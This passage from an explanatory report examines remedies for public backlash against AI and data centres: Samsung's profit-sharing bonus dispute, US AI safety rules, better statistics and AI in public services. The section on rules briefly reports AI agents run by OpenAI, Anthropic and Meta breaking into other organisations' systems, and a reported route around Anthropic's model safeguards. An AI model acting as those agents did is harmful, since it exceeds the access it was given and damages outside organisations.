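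The same is true of help for workers. The large AI developers are funding a $500 million programme that will test wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when someone who loses a job takes a worse-paid one. The programme equals less than 0.1% of the hyperscalers' spending in 2026 and won't reassure many people who fear for their jobs, though it is unfair to judge it as a full remedy because it is meant to find out what works.

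### What Samsung's workers won

The Samsung dispute is the clearest case in 2026 of workers demanding and getting a share of AI profits. Samsung makes memory chips for AI data centres, and its operating profit in the first quarter was about 750% higher than a year earlier. Its workers knew that a rival, SK hynix, had paid bonuses more than three times as large as theirs in 2025 (Sobhan, 2026, *Samsung avoids strike as workers approve massive bonus deal*). After five months of dispute, they threatened an 18-day strike. A union leader claimed that the strike would cost the company 18 trillion won (about $12 billion) in profit.

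The two sides reached a deal on 20 May, the day before the strike was due to start. Quartz (2026) reported that 73.7% of the union members who voted approved it. The Online Citizen's *Samsung chip workers ratify wage deal with bonus worth up to US$400,000* (2026) gives the main terms:

- Samsung puts 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit into a special bonus, with no upper limit on the total.
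- It pays the bonus in shares, for at least ten years.
- The division must earn more than 200 trillion won a year from 2026 to 2028, and more than 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035.

At the 200 trillion won threshold, the special bonus would total 21 trillion won, or about $178,000 for each of the 78,000 eligible employees. Based on Samsung's high profits, Sobhan estimated that the 2026 bonus would be about $370,000 per employee.

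The deal averted the strike but started a dispute among employees. Financial News (2026) reported that 80.6% of voters in the largest union approved it, compared with 21.1% in the National Samsung Electronics Union, which had members in both the chip division and the division that makes televisions, appliances and phones. Staff in the latter division received a one-off payment of 6 million won (about $4,000), according to Kwon's (2026) report on an October parliamentary hearing. By June, the largest union had reportedly lost its status as a majority union after many members left (Fan, 2026).

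The dispute was still going on in December. iNews24 (2026) reported that the National Samsung Electronics Union had voted to reject the special bonus and prepare legal action, and that all its delegates from the chip division had resigned in protest. The largest union insisted that the agreement remained valid. The labour ministry had issued guidance that unions can't legally hold a labour dispute over bonuses tied to a fixed share of profits, which would make a similar strike threat harder. Subcontractors have received nothing under the deal, and the largest union's leader told parliament that he would consider their contribution in the 2027 talks.

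SK hynix reached a bonus agreement with its production workers without a labour dispute. The workers rejected an offer to pay 60% of their bonuses in one form and 40% in another, then accepted half in cash and half in shares in September, with 57% in favour, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*.

Sharing the gains therefore worked for people who could stop production. Residents have similar power while a developer needs a permit, but a graduate who can't find a first job does not. The Samsung case also shows that people who narrowly miss out on a generous payment may become the new opponents. Residents of Sugarloaf Township, Pennsylvania, are fighting a power line that would probably supply the data centre in Hazle Township, but they wouldn't be eligible for the $10,000.

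### Rules against cyberattacks and biological threats

The American government had already acted against a specific danger when The Economist published its leader. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from offering its most capable models to foreign nationals, after Amazon had reported a possible way around their safeguards. Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for all users. According to Platformer, the department lifted the restrictions after the company agreed to detect and deal with security risks, but didn't publish a clear standard for what it would consider safe.

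The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is a more general attempt. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026). The commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know exactly what the auditors will check.

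By 4 December, Congress had passed none of the three main proposals for binding AI rules. Transformer (2026), a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsor or status | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
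| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for harm that models cause unintentionally |

None of this lowers power bills or makes cooling fans quieter. If a resident objects only to the cost of electricity, OpenAI's hiring an auditor gives them no reason to change their mind.

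Yet of the four remedies, rules of this kind have the best evidence behind them. In the AI Policy Institute's experiment, mandatory safeguards cut support for banning a local data centre from 57% to 38%, even though they included nothing about electricity or water. Some people who oppose a data centre nearby evidently also object to the technology inside it, or to companies that seem to answer to nobody.

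The experiment is limited because the institute campaigns for AI regulation and the question was hypothetical. The safeguards also included protections for workers, which fit The Economist's first remedy as much as its second, and all the safeguards were mandatory, while the accord is voluntary. Five weeks after companies signed the accord, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. That was probably too soon to test the accord fairly, since the companies had not yet carried out their commitments.

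There is demand for such rules. Hendrix linked the debate in the autumn to a series of incidents in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. A law that prevented such incidents would remove a reason for distrust. But if one happened despite the law, it would still cause anger, and voters might then trust the regulator less as well.

In *The Coming AI Backlash*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire recommends much the same remedies as The Economist: safety rules at home, widely shared gains and a larger lead over China. He expects AI to be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election because its disruptive effects will be personal to voters by then. If he is right, rules adopted now would need to deal with job losses as well as cyberattacks to have much effect on how people vote.

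### What better statistics could settle

Several disputes over AI continue partly because nobody collects the relevant figures. The trackers count refused projects but don't reliably follow what developers build instead. American construction statistics cover the buildings but leave out most of the computers. Studies of young workers measure different things and reach different conclusions. Residents often can't find out how much water a planned data centre will use on the hottest days.

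Two official reviews have begun since June, each as part of a halt on data centres. New York's governor ordered a study of the centres' local effects, and the Texas grid operator is auditing them. Each review covers one state, and neither would show how AI is affecting jobs.

The Federation of American Scientists, a private organisation, has collected taxable property values over time in six places with data centres. These figures are directly relevant to Fasnacht's fear about his home, but six places are too few to predict what would happen to the value of a house in a gated resort in Pennsylvania.

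Freiman added countering myths to this remedy, and some officials think it is needed. One told the federation's researchers that the national movement against data centres was "largely misinformed or uninformed", and that they spent most of their time trying to establish a common understanding of the facts. NorthPoint also complained of misinformation in its letters to Hazle Township. But a developer and an official who deals with angry residents are not neutral judges, and neither has shown that better-informed residents object less.

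The facts don't all favour the industry, either. Someone in Virginia who studied the evidence would worry less about the nation's water but more about the price of electricity capacity, and would learn that a finished data centre employs very few people. Facts about one project are also unlikely to satisfy people who oppose every project. The federation's interviewees said that, over the previous six to twelve months, blanket opposition had replaced complaints about noise, air pollution and distance from homes.

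Better statistics would probably help more with bargaining than with persuasion. Without reliable figures on house prices, nobody can tell whether $10,000 is generous or too little, and a town that doesn't know what a data centre will cost its residents can't negotiate proper compensation. Better statistics could therefore make compensation work better, even if they changed few opinions themselves.

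### AI in public services

The fourth remedy is based on the idea that people stop fearing a technology once it makes their lives better. Freiman mentioned health care and education as places to start.

In one of the largest measured trials, the UK's Government Digital Service (2025) gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, for three months in late 2024. The participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. In a separate evaluation of its own use of Copilot, the Department for Business and Trade found that staff saved time on some tasks, but found no good evidence that this made them more productive.

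Even if the full 26 minutes were real, the public would hardly notice. A civil servant who drafts emails faster doesn't shorten a patient's wait for an operation unless managers use the saved time for that purpose. For the remedy to work, people would have to get a better service, know that AI was the reason, and conclude that AI was good in general.

The last step looks doubtful because, although frequent users of AI may be keener on data centres, the Rutgers survey found daily users hardly less worried about AI itself. Platformer noted that studies have repeatedly found executives more enthusiastic about AI than their employees. Both groups see the same technology at work, but executives are more likely to benefit from lower labour costs.

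Using AI in public services could produce the same division. If a government uses it to employ fewer people, taxpayers may benefit while clerks and teaching assistants find their fears confirmed. A serious AI mistake in a benefits office or hospital would also attract more attention than thousands of slightly shorter waits.

### When the interests really conflict

The Economist's approach assumes that AI benefits society as a whole and that governments can persuade most people of this. A critic can reply that many opponents already understand their own interests, so the industry's problem isn't communication. Platformer made a version of this argument in the week after the editorial appeared. It acknowledged that technology companies had begun to address the harm they caused but argued that the harm was growing faster than their plans to deal with it.

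Its newest example was the price of electronics. Data centres were buying most of the world's memory and storage chips. Apple had raised the prices of MacBooks and iPads by as much as 25%, and Microsoft was raising the price of an Xbox by $100 to $150. Average prices for computer software and accessories had risen by 15%. People who live nowhere near a data centre pay these higher prices too, but they can't refuse a permit, so developers have no reason to negotiate with them.

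The reply is that compensation is meant to settle conflicts of interest, and that large gains from AI would pay for it. Samsung's workers and shareholders understood each other but wanted the same money, and they divided it. On this view, the first remedy addresses the critic's objection, while a campaign against myths would not.

Compensation works best where the loss can be measured in money and the losers are easy to identify. It works fairly well for electricity bills, and for lost wages if governments are willing to tax the gains. It would do little for Annie Vinatieri, who has spent almost two years fighting the power line in Sugarloaf Township and told AFP that no amount of money could replace the area's beauty and tranquillity. Her neighbour Erika Cook, who taps maple trees for syrup, may be legally forced to give up part of her land for a transmission tower, though she would be entitled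 to payment.
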